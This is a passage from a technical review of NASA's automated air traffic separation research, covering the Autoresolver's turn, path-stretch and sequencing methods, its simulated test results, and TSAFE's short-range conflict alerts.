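where *t* is the time until the aircraft turns back and *φ* is the angle of the turn. For a turn of 6 degrees held for 10 minutes, the delay is only about 3 seconds. For 20 degrees it is 36 seconds. The earliest safe moment to turn back is when the return path, seen from the other aircraft, would also just touch the circle.

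Fukuda and Erzberger (1998), in *Strategic Conflict Resolution Methods of Aircraft*, derived the turns and speed changes needed for conflicts of this kind. In their examples, turns worked well when the aircraft met nearly head-on or crossed at a large angle, and speed changes worked well when the angle between their courses was small. The 2006 program makes limited use of speed changes except for arrivals. They lose most of their value when less than 6 minutes remain, because changing ground speed by 10 knots for 6 minutes shifts an aircraft's position by only one mile.

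Erzberger calls the best of the four turns optimal because it gives the least delay for the required separation. It is optimal only if both aircraft fly straight and level at constant speed from their present positions until well past the encounter. The calculation also assumes that turns are instantaneous, speeds do not change during the manoeuvre, and there is no wind. If any of these assumptions fails, the turn may not be optimal or even keep the aircraft apart.

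The enlarged circle gives some protection but adds delay. If secondary conflicts rule out every turn calculated for 7 miles, the program repeats the calculation for 10 miles, which gives up to eight turns in all. These turns are optimal only for the original pair of aircraft, because the formula doesn't include other traffic.

Erzberger at first gave the program only one method for turns, the separation circle. Many trials failed in simulation because real flight plans contained bends and altitude changes that violated the method's assumptions. He therefore added the path stretch, which the 2006 program uses for the great majority of conflicts that need a turn. The program tries the separation circle first only when the planned paths meet that method's assumptions.

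### The path stretch

Delaying one aircraft's arrival at the crossing point may keep it clear of the other. The path stretch creates this delay with a triangular detour. The aircraft leaves its route and flies straight to a temporary waypoint, then straight to a return point further along the route.

For a given delay and speed, the length of the detour is fixed. All the waypoints that produce this length lie on an ellipse whose foci are the aircraft's starting position and the return point. The program can move the waypoint along this ellipse, changing the angle of the turn to avoid other aircraft without changing the delay.

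Let *R1* be the direct distance from the start to the return point, *d* the extra distance that produces the delay, and *ψ* the angle between the outward leg and the direct line. Call the outward leg *R_v* and the return leg *R_r*. The two legs together have length *R1 + d*, and the law of cosines relates them to the angle:

*R_v + R_r = R1 + d*

*R_r² = R_v² + R1² − 2 R_v R1 cos ψ*

Eliminating *R_r* gives the length of the outward leg:

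*R_v = (R1 + d/2) / (1 + (R1/d)(1 − cos ψ))*

For example, a jet might be flying at 450 knots on an original route that runs directly to a return point 100 nautical miles away. To delay it by one minute, the program must lengthen the route by the 7.5 miles the jet covers in that time, so *d* = 7.5 and the two legs must add up to 107.5 miles.

The program first finds the angle that would make the legs equal:

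*cos ψ = R1 / (R1 + d) = 100 / 107.5*

This symmetric angle is about 21.5 degrees. The program chooses from four standard angles, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and starts with the smallest one larger than the symmetric angle, here 30 degrees. With 30 degrees, the formula gives an outward leg of about 37.2 miles and leaves 70.3 miles for the return leg. At its farthest, the jet is 18.6 miles from the direct line.

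The program skips an outward angle of 15 degrees because the sharper turn should come at the start of the detour, so that the aircraft rejoins its route smoothly. At 15 degrees, the aircraft would have to turn by about 31 degrees at the return point, compared with only about 15 degrees when the outward angle is 30 degrees.

If a 30-degree turn fails in one direction, the program tries the other direction, then 45 and 60 degrees. The outward leg shrinks to 21.2 miles at 45 degrees and 13.5 miles at 60 degrees. The delay is still one minute, but the jet flies through different airspace. If the detector finds the original conflict on the outward leg, the program chooses a larger angle. If it finds a conflict on the return leg, the program may increase the delay, which moves the search to a larger ellipse.

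The formula does not guarantee that the aircraft will be far enough apart. Suppose two jets flying at 450 knots on courses at right angles would reach the same point at the same moment. If one arrived a minute later along its original path, they would pass only 5.3 miles apart. This satisfies the 5-mile standard but fails the check in later versions, which adds a 2-mile margin. A detour also changes the geometry, so the program always has to compute the full path and test it.

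If the original route has a bend, it already takes the jet longer than the direct line, so the program adds this difference to the delay before calculating the detour. It may also test the direct line itself, which would save time. If too little distance is left for a detour with angles of up to 60 degrees, the program moves the return point further along the route.

The path stretch is not guaranteed to minimize delay, but it does not require both aircraft to be flying straight at constant speed. It can also make an aircraft arrive at a chosen time, which is useful near airports, where aircraft on converging routes have to reach the same fix at intervals.

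### Choosing the solution with the least delay

The 2006 program took the first solution that worked. According to Tech Briefs, a second version, the Multi Resolver, followed in 2007. It looks for an altitude change, a turn and a speed change for each of the two aircraft, which gives up to six solutions, and picks the one with the least delay. Kupfer, Farley and colleagues report in *Automated Conflict Resolution* that the program tested all the aircraft for conflicts and calculated the solutions in less than a second, so it was still fast enough for real-time use with the wider search.

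By 2010 the search had grown again, partly because controllers and pilots who used the program in simulations wanted alternatives. Pilots offered a climb often asked whether they could descend instead, to avoid turbulence or save fuel. Erzberger and colleagues describe a version that can test about 128 paths for one conflict and produce up to 15 solutions:

| Type of manoeuvre | Paths it can test | Solutions it can produce |
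|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a later waypoint | 2 | 2 |
| Altitude change | about 16 | 4 |
| Turn by the separation-circle method | 6 | 1 |
| Parallel route to one side | 4 | 2 |
| Path stretch | about 80 | 4 |
| Speed change | about 20 | 2 |

The Autoresolver usually chooses the direct route when it is available. Many flight plans contain a bend, and cutting it out can resolve a conflict and save time. The parallel route, typically 10 miles to one side of the original and up to 200 miles long, can give a faster aircraft room to overtake a slower one. A controller could also easily assign this route by voice, because the pilot of a suitably equipped aircraft needs only the distance to one side and the length.

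Some rules can stop the Autoresolver from choosing the solution with the least delay. Some protect arrivals, which have less freedom to move, and aircraft close to the edge of the airspace. Others prevent the program from moving the same flight repeatedly. In the version that Kupfer and colleagues tested, if both aircraft had already manoeuvred more than once, the program chose to move the one with less accumulated delay. If no solution satisfies the rules, the program uses one that breaks them, since keeping the aircraft apart matters more.

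Comparing solutions is a clear improvement over accepting the first one, because it doesn't rely on the assumption that altitude changes are best. But airlines care about more than delay, and the 2010 program's ranking leaves out turbulence and the best altitude for fuel. The pilots' requests for alternatives therefore pointed to a real omission.

### Putting arrivals in order

Near a busy airport, aircraft also have to cross the arrival fix in a workable order, with enough time between them. The 2010 version added an Arrival Manager for this, which treats too short a gap as a new kind of conflict, a sequencing conflict. The minimum gap is usually at least about one minute. At a ground speed of 300 knots, an aircraft covers 5 miles in that time, so a shorter gap would tend to break the separation standard.

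An aircraft enters the sequence when it is 20 minutes from the fix. The Arrival Manager orders new aircraft first-come, first-served by estimated arrival time. For each in turn, it finds the earliest arrival time that leaves the required gap, then searches for a conflict-free path that meets that time. It tries speed changes first, then path stretches. If neither works, it delays the arrival slightly and tries again.

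Once an aircraft has a time and a path, the program normally keeps them fixed, even though a different order might sometimes reduce the total delay. Changing the plans of earlier aircraft whenever a new one appeared would make the sequence unstable. Erzberger and colleagues also thought that fixing the order once was fairer.

An aircraft may still appear unexpectedly, for example because of an emergency or a diversion around a storm. The program then looks for the next gap between scheduled aircraft that is at least twice the minimum. In one example, this placed the unexpected aircraft behind two others that it would have preceded and delayed it by about 2.5 minutes. The first path that met the new arrival time conflicted with another arrival, so the program changed the angle of the path stretch without changing the arrival time.

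The program solves conflicts among arrivals before those involving other traffic, and it starts with the busiest fix at the busiest airport. While working on one stream of arrivals, it ignores conflicts with aircraft it has not yet processed and deals with them later. This leaves the remaining conflicts in quieter traffic, where there should be more room to solve them.

The definition of a conflict has stayed this broad. *Validation of an Automated System for Arrival Traffic Management* (Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a future violation of a separation or schedule requirement.

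### Steering around storms

The other addition in 2010 was a program that finds routes around storm cells between 4 and 30 minutes ahead. It represents each cell as a polygon and draws a line from the aircraft that just touches the polygon's edge. It then draws a second one back from the point where the aircraft will rejoin its route. The point where they cross becomes a temporary waypoint. The program does this on both sides of the storm and chooses the shorter route.

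If the lines do not cross, or the aircraft would have to turn by more than 90 degrees at the waypoint, the program uses two waypoints. It moves one outwards in steps of 10 miles and recalculates the other each time, until it finds the shortest two-waypoint route.

A route around a storm can create a conflict with another aircraft. The Autoresolver first tries a change of altitude, which leaves the route unchanged. If that fails, it stretches the path and checks that the detour does not lead back into the storm. It normally deals with storms before conflicts between aircraft, but reverses the order if the aircraft would lose separation within 4 minutes.

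The method has no information about cloud height, so it never sends an aircraft over the top of a storm, although pilots sometimes choose to fly there. It also assumes that other software has already merged cells separated by narrow corridors into one large cell, so it cannot find a route through a narrow gap between storms, as in Erzberger's 2004 example.

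## What simulated traffic showed about the Autoresolver

Erzberger first tested the Autoresolver on a simulated day of traffic over Cleveland, where it resolved every conflict except some between arrivals heading for the same crowded fix. Later versions resolved every conflict in heavier traffic and other airspace, as long as each aircraft flew exactly as predicted. The success rate fell by a few percentage points when aircraft strayed from their predicted paths, and by much more in storms.

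### The 2006 test over Cleveland

Erzberger ran the program in NASA's Airspace Concept Evaluation System (ACES), a fast-time simulator that simulates each flight from departure to destination. He chose Cleveland Center's airspace, which had a reputation as some of the busiest and most complex in the country. The traffic came from the flight plans of all US flights on 21 April 2005. To simulate growth, he added copies of flights between the same pairs of cities and shifted the copies' departure times.

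He aimed for two and three times the original traffic nationwide. The growth model added proportionally more flights around Cleveland, so Cleveland's centre handled about 2.5 and 3.7 times its original number of flights. In the results, an arrival conflict is one between two aircraft less than 20 minutes from the same arrival fix.

| | Original traffic | About 2 times | About 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
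| Flights in 24 hours | 7,000 | 17,800 | 26,000 |
| Conflicts detected | 830 | 3,574 | 5,963 |
| Non-arrival conflicts resolved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average delay, non-arrival | 22 seconds | 25 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Arrival conflicts resolved | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Average delay, arrival | 76 seconds | 86 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Trials rejected for a secondary conflict, per non-arrival conflict | 0.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
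| The same, per arrival conflict | 3.5 | 8 | 6.2 |

Conflicts increase faster than traffic because each added aircraft can conflict with all the others. At the highest traffic level, there were about seven times as many conflicts, compared with the nearly 14 times expected from the usual rule that conflicts grow with the square of the traffic. Erzberger thought the increase was smaller because airways and fixed cruising levels already keep many aircraft apart.

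While conflicts rose sevenfold, the average non-arrival delay rose by only 9 seconds. Erzberger took this as a sign that there was still free airspace to move aircraft into, even at the highest traffic level. But altitude changes became harder to find, falling from 58 percent of solutions in the original traffic to 48 percent at the highest level. Turns made up part of the difference.

The test was harder than real operations in one respect. ACES did not simulate the handoff from neighbouring centres, so the program detected a conflict only after the aircraft had entered Cleveland's airspace. By then many conflicts were very close to a loss of separation, and the program still had to try to resolve any with more than a minute left before that point.

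Erzberger blamed the unresolved arrival conflicts on his 5-minute cap on the delay from any one solution. Nothing upstream limited how many aircraft headed for each fix. At the higher traffic levels, more aircraft converged on some fixes than could cross them in the available time, so some conflicts had no solution within the cap. He examined the failures and found no other cause.

A later test supports him. When Erzberger and colleagues removed the 5-minute cap from the 2010 version, it put all the arrivals into a conflict-free sequence at two and three times the traffic, but with very large delays. The program can therefore keep arrivals apart even in an overloaded stream, but something else has to prevent the overload. Erzberger acknowledged that the 2006 averages understate arrival delays because they leave out the failed cases, which would have needed the longest delays.

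Arrival conflicts caused more rejected trials at twice the traffic than at three times. This remained unexplained, though Erzberger suspected the method used to generate the artificial extra flights.

### Other airspace and later versions

Engineers had designed and tuned the program on Cleveland's traffic, so it might have done worse elsewhere. Kupfer and colleagues tested it in the Cleveland, Fort Worth and New York centres, using the version that compares up to six solutions for each conflict. They used traffic from 19 April 2007, at its actual level and at two and three times that level. The program resolved all of the more than 27,000 conflicts in the nine runs and left none for TSAFE.

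In an earlier study led by Todd Farley, the Autoresolver had resolved 99.3 percent of conflicts over Cleveland at doubled traffic, leaving 18 arrival conflicts for TSAFE. Kupfer and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from changes to the program or from the choice of a different day. They also capped growth in arrivals at hub airports at 50 percent, even when they tripled overall demand, because the program still had limited ability to sequence arrivals. The test therefore excluded much of the overload that had caused the 2006 failures.

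The efficiency of the solutions varied much more than the success rate. Nearly all arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth crossed one of four fixes. At doubled traffic, conflicts between merging arrivals in the Fort Worth centre rose from 398 to 2,362, and the average delay from resolving one reached 74 seconds. Across all the runs, the program moved 11 to 20 percent of flights, most of them only once, but in Fort Worth's heavier traffic it moved a few arrivals 15 to 19 times each.

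Part of this came from the simulator, ACES, which used a simplified layout of the airspace around Dallas. Streams of arrivals for neighbouring airports crossed in ways that real procedures would prevent. New York had a more detailed layout with 12 fixes, and its arrival delays stayed close to those of other traffic. The researchers also excluded some conflicts with unusually large delays or time savings, which they judged to be artefacts. The delay figures are therefore less reliable than the count of resolved conflicts.

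By 2010 the program had its Arrival Manager and a wider choice of manoeuvres. Erzberger and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic over Cleveland, with up to 26,833 flights and 10,865 conflicts in a day. It resolved every non-arrival conflict. Average delays rose from a few seconds to about 10 seconds, roughly a third of those in 2006. Much of the improvement came from choosing the solution with the least delay. In 11 to 12 percent of cases that was a direct route, which saves time.

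The average delay for Detroit arrivals in the original traffic was 48 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for the whole centre in 2006. The program also found more than one solution for 99 percent of en route conflicts and 84 percent of arrival conflicts, so it usually had an alternative if a pilot refused the first choice.

### What a 100 percent rate means

In these simulations, aircraft flew exactly as predicted. Kupfer and colleagues state that ACES added no errors in wind or flying, and that pilots and the data link caused no delay. The detector therefore found every conflict, and an aircraft given a new path always followed it. The program still aimed for 7 miles of separation instead of 5, which only made solutions harder to find because there were no errors for the extra margin to absorb.

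A 100 percent resolution rate under these conditions is good evidence that the search works. In the airspace tested, three times the traffic still left room for a solution to every conflict, and a list of fairly simple manoeuvres was varied enough to find it. Neither was known beforehand. The rate doesn't measure how often the system would miss a conflict or how often an aircraft would fail to carry out a solution.

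The Autoresolver's search did not fail on any of the roughly 27,600 conflicts in the nine runs, but a finite sample cannot rule out failures. If those conflicts were a random sample, the true failure rate would be below about 1 in 9,200, with 95 percent confidence. Cleveland alone had about 1,000 conflicts a day at ordinary traffic levels, so a rate just under that limit would mean a failure there about every nine days. The conflict would then pass to TSAFE, and the failure would not usually be dangerous. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample was not random, as all the traffic was derived from a single day with little stormy weather.

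The tests also left out equipment faults. In 2006 Erzberger named fault detection and recovery as the most important functions still to be added before the program could enter service. Researchers could not easily fill these gaps with live trials. As late as 2022, Windhorst and colleagues considered it infeasible to let the automated system control real arrivals, so they used a fast-time simulation to compare its fuel efficiency with that of controllers at Newark.

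### When aircraft do not fly exactly as predicted

Aweiss, Farrahi and colleagues, in *Analysis of a Real-Time Separation Assurance System with Integrated Time-in-Trail Spacing*, tested the program under slightly more realistic conditions. They ran it in CTAS, NASA's advisory software, which can also simulate traffic in real time. Its simulated aircraft follow their assigned paths imperfectly. The traffic came from three 3-hour recordings made at Fort Worth Center in September 2009, and they ran the tests at the original traffic level and at about twice that level.

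The program resolved just over 96 percent of 932 conflicts in the original traffic and just over 94 percent of 2,931 in the doubled traffic. It left up to about 37 conflicts unresolved in the first case and 176 in the second, even though the researchers had set the detector's separation thresholds to 7 miles horizontally and, when either aircraft was climbing or descending, 1,500 feet vertically.

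Kupfer and colleagues had resolved 100 percent of conflicts in the same centre at ordinary traffic levels. The comparison is rough because the days, the program version and the simulator differed. Still, the drop appeared with only mild errors. The simulator itself produced the imperfect flying, and the researchers did not add wind errors or delays in pilots' responses.

Aweiss and colleagues also ran the traffic with and without the Arrival Manager. Merging arrivals made up less than a quarter of the flights but more than half of the conflicts. With the Arrival Manager on, fewer pairs crossed a fix less than the minimum of one minute apart, and those that did fell short by less. The share of conflicts resolved also rose slightly, so requiring arrivals to be spaced in time did not make conflicts harder to resolve.

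These rates are close to the minimum that NASA researchers McNally and Thipphavong thought an automated system would need. They expected that it would have to detect and resolve "probably well over 95%" of conflicts before they became short-range problems. They also studied how uncertainty could lead to losses of separation, and listed its main sources as wind, aircraft weight, speed during climbs and descents, the aircraft's next waypoint, and data-link delay.

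A small speed error can matter because the resulting position error grows with time. Suppose a jet flies at 459 knots when the ground system expects 450, an error of 2 percent. After 8 minutes it is 1.2 miles ahead of its predicted position, which is within a 2-mile margin, but after 20 minutes it is 3 miles ahead. Lauderdale varied this kind of error in *The Effects of Speed Uncertainty on a Separation Assurance Algorithm* to measure how it affected conflict detection and resolution.

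Climbs leave less room for error because the vertical standard is only 1,000 feet. A heavily loaded jet climbs more slowly than a light one, and the ground system may not have its weight. If the system predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the jet climbs at only 1,800, after 5 minutes the jet is 1,000 feet lower than expected. The system could then fail to detect a conflict until little time remains. It could also move an aircraft to avoid a conflict that would never have happened.

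Lauderdale, Cone and Bowe (2011), in *Relative Significance of Trajectory Prediction Errors on an Automated Separation Assurance Algorithm*, compared the effects of different prediction errors. They reasoned that every missed alert, false alert and loss of separation results from at least one such error. The program was most sensitive to errors in the top of descent, the point where an aircraft leaves its cruising altitude to descend toward the airport. In these simulations the aircraft's own flight management computer set that point, and the ground system had to predict it.

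The top of descent causes trouble because aircraft often cruise exactly 1,000 feet apart. If a jet at 35,000 feet starts down a minute early while another is passing below it at 34,000, they lose separation almost at once. Waiting for a better prediction does not help much, because the ground system's estimate of the descent point generally does not improve as the aircraft approaches it, whereas an error in speed has less effect as the conflict gets closer.

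NASA researchers therefore added a vertical buffer around the predicted top of descent to keep the airspace just below and ahead of that point clear. In fast-time simulations, the buffer cut losses of separation from this kind of error by more than 80 percent. But it also increased the total number of manoeuvres by about 50 percent, and many of these would have been unnecessary if the program had used the true descent point. A better long-term solution is for each aircraft to send its planned descent point to the ground.

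They also tried replacing the yes-or-no prediction of a conflict with a probability, based on how accurate past predictions had been for similar flights. This reduced missed alerts and false alerts by just over 5 percent each. When the program considered the probability of a new conflict as well as the delay in choosing a solution, it needed fewer manoeuvres and caused less total delay. The gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from the descent buffer, which suggests that finding out what an aircraft intends to do helps more than estimating it with better statistics.

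### Storms

Storms make conflicts harder to resolve because they close airspace the program could otherwise use and push aircraft into the space that remains. Love, Chan and Lee (2009), in *Analysis of Automated Aircraft Conflict Resolution and Weather Avoidance*, adapted the Autoresolver to steer aircraft around storms as well as other aircraft. They tested it in CTAS with simulated traffic in Indianapolis Center. The storm areas came from a model that predicts where pilots will choose to deviate, and the program rejected any route through a gap narrower than a set width.

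In simulation, the Autoresolver resolved 96 percent of conflicts between aircraft when there was no weather to avoid, 91 percent in heavy traffic with moderate weather, and 72 percent in heavy traffic with bad weather. Bogdanovic and Mao (2023), in *Conflict resolution in the case of convective weather cell circumvention*, treat these results as proof that the method is effective, which is a generous reading. They also report that bad weather raised the number of conflicts about fourfold in heavy traffic and sixfold in medium traffic.

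Bad weather increases the number of conflicts and also lowers the program's success rate, so unresolved conflicts increase more than the drop in success rate alone would suggest. If heavy traffic produced 100 conflicts in clear weather and the program resolved 96 percent of them, 4 would remain. In bad weather the same traffic would produce about 400 conflicts, and a 72 percent success rate would leave about 112 unresolved, or about 28 times as many.

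The study's design probably made the program look worse than it was. Love, Chan and Lee allowed only horizontal manoeuvres because of limits in their research software, although altitude changes had supplied about half of the solutions over Cleveland. Refai and Windhorst, in *Impact of Tactical and Strategic Weather Avoidance on Separation Assurance*, add that the study treated each storm as if it were an aircraft approaching head-on. Formulas meant to keep two aircraft 5 miles apart do not suit a storm many times that size. The study also left some secondary conflicts unresolved and counted them as failures. The 72 percent figure therefore applies to an early adaptation, and the later storm-avoidance program might do better in the same conditions.

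Refai and Windhorst tested that later program with 4,800 flights across the country and the heavy storms of 27 July 2006. The program looked up to 30 minutes ahead and updated routes every minute. In some runs they added a second planner, which rerouted flights around storms between 20 minutes and two hours ahead and revised the routes every 15 minutes. They too left out altitude changes.

With both planners, the system prevented about 94 percent of the storm entries that would otherwise have occurred. It left 135 entries, which was 13 percent fewer than with the short-range program alone. An aircraft counted as entering a storm if it flew into an area that pilots had at least a 60 percent chance of avoiding, according to the forecasting model. Such an entry is less dangerous than coming too close to another aircraft.

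Forecast errors caused 110 of the 135 storm entries. Some storm cells appeared too close for the aircraft to avoid, and others moved or grew differently from the forecast. Wider margins around known cells might prevent some of these entries, but only better forecasts would help with the cells that appeared suddenly. In 10 other cases the program failed to detect or resolve the problem, and in 4 another manoeuvre sent the aircraft into the storm. In the remaining 11, the aircraft was already in the storm when its en route flight began.

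Avoiding storms also made it harder to keep aircraft apart. Detours concentrated traffic near the edges of the storms, so the program had to test more paths for each conflict, and its solutions caused more delay. The short-range storm detours added four to five times as much total delay as resolving conflicts did. Adding the longer-range planner reduced total delay by 18 percent and helped some flights far more. One flight changed its route eight times under the short-range program and was delayed by 28 minutes, compared with 5 minutes when the longer-range planner had already adjusted its route.

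## How TSAFE detects conflicts in the last minutes

Because aircraft do not always fly as planned, TSAFE predicts two paths for each one, one based on the flight plan and one made without it, and gives an alert if either leads to a conflict. This catches conflicts that Conflict Alert misses but tends to raise more false alerts. Erzberger accepted the extra false alerts in en route airspace, but near airports they became so frequent that NASA changed the method.

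### Two paths and four pairings

The simplest prediction method, and the main one Conflict Alert uses, is dead reckoning, which projects an aircraft's path in a straight line from its present position and velocity. According to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, the version used near airports also has filters for aircraft that are already close together or manoeuvring.

Dead reckoning does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it still works when a pilot makes a mistake. But it cannot predict a change in an aircraft's path. If a controller clears a jet to descend through the altitude of another jet just below it, dead reckoning shows no conflict until the descent has begun, and by then the jets may already have lost separation.

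The alternative is to rely on the flight plan and predict upcoming turns and level-offs from the assigned route and altitude. This fails when the aircraft is not following the plan, which is common because controllers often turn aircraft off their routes by voice. The TSAFE prototype could accept an assigned heading as an input, but Paielli and Bach (2013) note in *TSAFE Interface Control Document v 2.0* that this input was not in use, so TSAFE could detect such a turn only from the radar track.

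Erzberger designed TSAFE to use both straight-line and flight-plan paths. For aircraft A and B, it compares the two straight-line paths, the two flight-plan paths, and each aircraft's straight-line path with the other's flight-plan path. These mixed comparisons find conflicts that both Conflict Alert and a long-range conflict probe miss. Suppose a controller has turned A off its route, and B is about to follow a bend in its own route that leads into A's path. Comparing the straight lines misses the conflict because B is going to turn, and comparing the flight plans misses it because A has left its plan. TSAFE finds it by comparing A's straight line with B's flight plan.

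TSAFE repeats the search at every radar update. As soon as a controller enters a new altitude for an aircraft, TSAFE also checks that aircraft against all other traffic in the centre. If it finds several conflicts for one aircraft, it gives priority to the one with the shortest time to first loss of separation.

### Late climbs and descents at the pilot's discretion

The two paths matter most after a controller issues a clearance and before the pilot acts on it. A pilot may start a climb several minutes after the controller clears it, and the ground system cannot predict exactly when.

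Suppose jet A is level at 33,000 feet when the controller clears it to 37,000. Jet B, level at 35,000 feet, will come within 5 miles of A in one minute, and jet C, level at 33,000 feet, will come within 5 miles in two and a half minutes. If A starts climbing immediately at 2,000 feet a minute, it reaches B's altitude just as B arrives, but it is 4,000 feet above C when C arrives. If the pilot waits three minutes, A stays safely below B but loses separation with C. The flight-plan path shows only the conflict with B, and dead reckoning, which assumes A stays level, shows only the one with C. TSAFE computes both paths, so it reports both conflicts. The two predictions move closer together once A begins to climb, but TSAFE keeps computing both in case the pilot departs from the usual climb, for example because of turbulence.

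Descents can be harder still. A controller may let the pilot choose when to start descending, as long as the aircraft crosses a fix near the airport at a set altitude. According to Erzberger, the start can vary by up to 5 minutes. A later start also makes the descent steeper, because the aircraft has less distance in which to lose the same height. A jet at 35,000 feet that must cross a fix 100 miles away at 11,000 feet needs to lose 240 feet per mile if it starts immediately. After 5 more minutes of level flight at 450 knots, it needs to lose 384 feet per mile.

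At each update, TSAFE checks one path that descends from the aircraft's present position and another that continues level, so it doesn't need to predict where the descent will start. Uncertainty about that point caused the most trouble for the Autoresolver in Lauderdale's simulations. TSAFE can protect both paths over 3 minutes, but doing so over 20 minutes would require keeping far too much airspace clear.

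### Cutting projections short, and when not to

Without some limit, the straight-line paths would cause constant false alerts. A jet climbing to 33,000 feet beneath another at 34,000 will normally level off in time, but its projected climb runs through the other jet's altitude. TSAFE therefore normally ends a dead-reckoning path at the altitude the controller has assigned. It also ends the path at a waypoint where the aircraft is due to turn.

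Ending the projection at the assigned altitude assumes that the pilot will level off there, as the controller intended. In case the pilot does not, TSAFE extends the projection past that altitude as the aircraft approaches it. If failing to level off would cause an immediate loss of separation, TSAFE issues a separate kind of warning, which Erzberger calls a critical manoeuvre. TSAFE applies the same idea to an aircraft that must finish a turn.

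Paielli's *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace* describes a real case in which a controller entered 19,000 feet into the computer for a climbing jet but told the pilot to climb to 23,000. Another aircraft was level at 20,000 feet. A prediction based on the entered altitude would have shown no conflict. In a replay, TSAFE detected the critical level-off about 90 seconds before the two aircraft lost separation, early enough for someone to confirm the altitude with the pilot.

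Levelling off 1,000 feet from another aircraft is also routine, and the warning looks the same whether or not the pilot has misheard. Most of these warnings would therefore concern pilots who were about to level off correctly. In 2013 Paielli and Bach still described these alerts as "optional and experimental".

### Replaying recorded operational errors

NASA tested the method on radar tracks and flight plans recorded during real operational errors. Paielli's set contained 100 randomly selected cases from en route airspace. In NASA's earlier detection study, about 43 percent of the errors occurred because a controller issued an altitude clearance that led directly to the loss of separation. About one in five involved an altitude that the controller and pilot had miscommunicated.

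In one of Paielli's cases, two jets were approaching nearly head-on at 35,000 and 36,000 feet. Thirty-nine seconds before they lost separation, the controller cleared the higher jet to descend to 28,000 feet. The controller entered the new altitude a few seconds later, and TSAFE immediately detected the conflict, while the jet was still level. In the actual event, the controller told the pilot to stop the descent 11 seconds after the loss of separation, and the jets came within 2 miles horizontally and 300 feet vertically.

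In some cases, no program could have detected the conflict in time. In one, a pilot accepted a descent clearance meant for another flight, read it back, and started down a few seconds later. The controller did not notice the mistake, and nothing in the computer showed that the aircraft was about to descend. It came within a mile of another aircraft, with 300 feet of vertical separation.

Erzberger reported in 2004 that TSAFE would have predicted the losses of separation earlier than Conflict Alert, with fewer missed alerts. Paielli wrote, after tests on more than 100 operational errors and other recorded traffic, that TSAFE gave timely alerts more consistently than Conflict Alert and raised substantially fewer false ones. Neither paper quantifies these differences, so they are evidence that TSAFE performs better but not of how much better. The lower false-alert rate is a little surprising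 because TSAFE searches four pairings, but cutting the projections short may explain it.

The choice of cases also favours TSAFE. When Conflict Alert warned a controller in time and the controller kept the aircraft apart, no operational error occurred, so the archive leaves out the older system's successes. The cases are still a good test of whether TSAFE, as a backup, can catch what the existing arrangements missed.

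### Why the method had to change near airports

Around a large airport, aircraft routinely fly close to the minimum separation and make large turns on the way to the runway. The minimum is usually 3 nautical miles, but it can fall to 2.5 close to the runway and rise to between 4 and 6 behind some larger aircraft because of the turbulence they leave. When Conflict Alert or TSAFE projects an aircraft's path straight ahead, the aircraft will often seem to be heading for another one even though it is about to make a normal turn. Facilities often switch Conflict Alert off or weaken it where false alerts are frequent.

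Tang, Robinson and Denery, in *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace* (2011), replaced the two paths with a single one that better reflects how arrivals and departures usually fly. If an aircraft is within half a mile of its expected route, the program predicts that it will continue to the next waypoint. If it is further away, the program predicts that it will fly straight ahead until it meets the route, then rejoin it.

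TSAFE needed a special rule for arrivals. Many arriving aircraft fly past the airport parallel to the runway, turn towards the runway's extended centreline, and then turn again to land. Controllers adjust the spacing between aircraft by delaying the first turn, so the published turning point is a poor predictor of where an aircraft will turn. TSAFE predicts straight flight until the radar shows three successive course changes in the same direction, and then predicts the turn.

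The new version also filters out momentary errors in the radar data. If the predicted loss of separation is more than 60 seconds away, it must appear in three consecutive updates before the program gives an alert. Between 30 and 60 seconds, two are enough. Below 30 seconds, the program alerts at once because waiting for confirmation would take too much of the time left.

Tang and colleagues compared this version with a two-path method modelled on en route TSAFE and a dead-reckoning method modelled on Conflict Alert. They measured warning times for 70 operational errors around Dallas-Fort Worth from 2007 to 2009, and counted false alerts in three half-hour recordings of traffic there. They classed an alert as false if no loss of separation followed and no controller or pilot appeared to have intervened to prevent one.

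| Method | Average warning | False alerts per hour without assigned altitudes | False alerts per hour with assigned altitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead reckoning | 38 seconds | 35 | 19 |
| Two paths | 44 seconds | 58 | 29 |
| One path based on expected route | 38 seconds | about 23 | 2 |

With assigned altitudes available, the two-path method gave 6 more seconds of warning on average but raised 27 more false alerts an hour. That is a poor trade for a controller who has to check each alert. The false alerts increased because the method combined those from both paths and allowed for a range of climb and descent rates.

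The figure of 2 false alerts an hour depends heavily on the program knowing the altitudes controllers have assigned. Controllers near airports usually assign these by voice without entering them into the computer, so Tang and colleagues found the stretches of level flight in the recordings and gave the program those altitudes as if controllers had entered them. The figure therefore shows what the method could do with complete information. With the information the computers really had, it raised about 23 false alerts an hour. The sample was also small. It contained three false alerts in an hour and a half, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 an hour.

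The warnings would still have been useful in many of the 70 cases, because in 66 of them the controller either took no action or acted only after the loss of separation. But in 15 cases all three methods gave less than 15 seconds' warning. Eight of these involved a sudden climb or descent caused by a controller's mistake, and four involved aircraft that turned away from the expected route. In two more, the aircraft had only just appeared on radar, and in the last one an aircraft levelled off unexpectedly. Better geometric calculations would help little in most of these cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that controllers enter an instruction before speaking it, so that the program can check it.

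### Visual approaches

In good weather, a pilot who can see the aircraft ahead may take over responsibility for staying clear of it. Controllers then let the two aircraft fly closer together, typically about 2.2 miles apart instead of the ordinary minimum of 3. A program that applied the ordinary minimum to these aircraft would raise alerts during normal operations, but one that ignored these aircraft would miss real danger.

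Tang, in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* (2020), addressed this with two kinds of alert. A separation alert warns that two aircraft under the controller's responsibility will break the standard. A safety alert uses a smaller distance and covers visual approaches, small aircraft flying by sight, and aircraft on radar that have no flight plan in the system. For visual approaches, the program combines the horizontal distance *r* and the vertical distance *h*, each divided by the minimum that would otherwise apply:

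*s = √((r / r_min)² + (h / h_min)²)*

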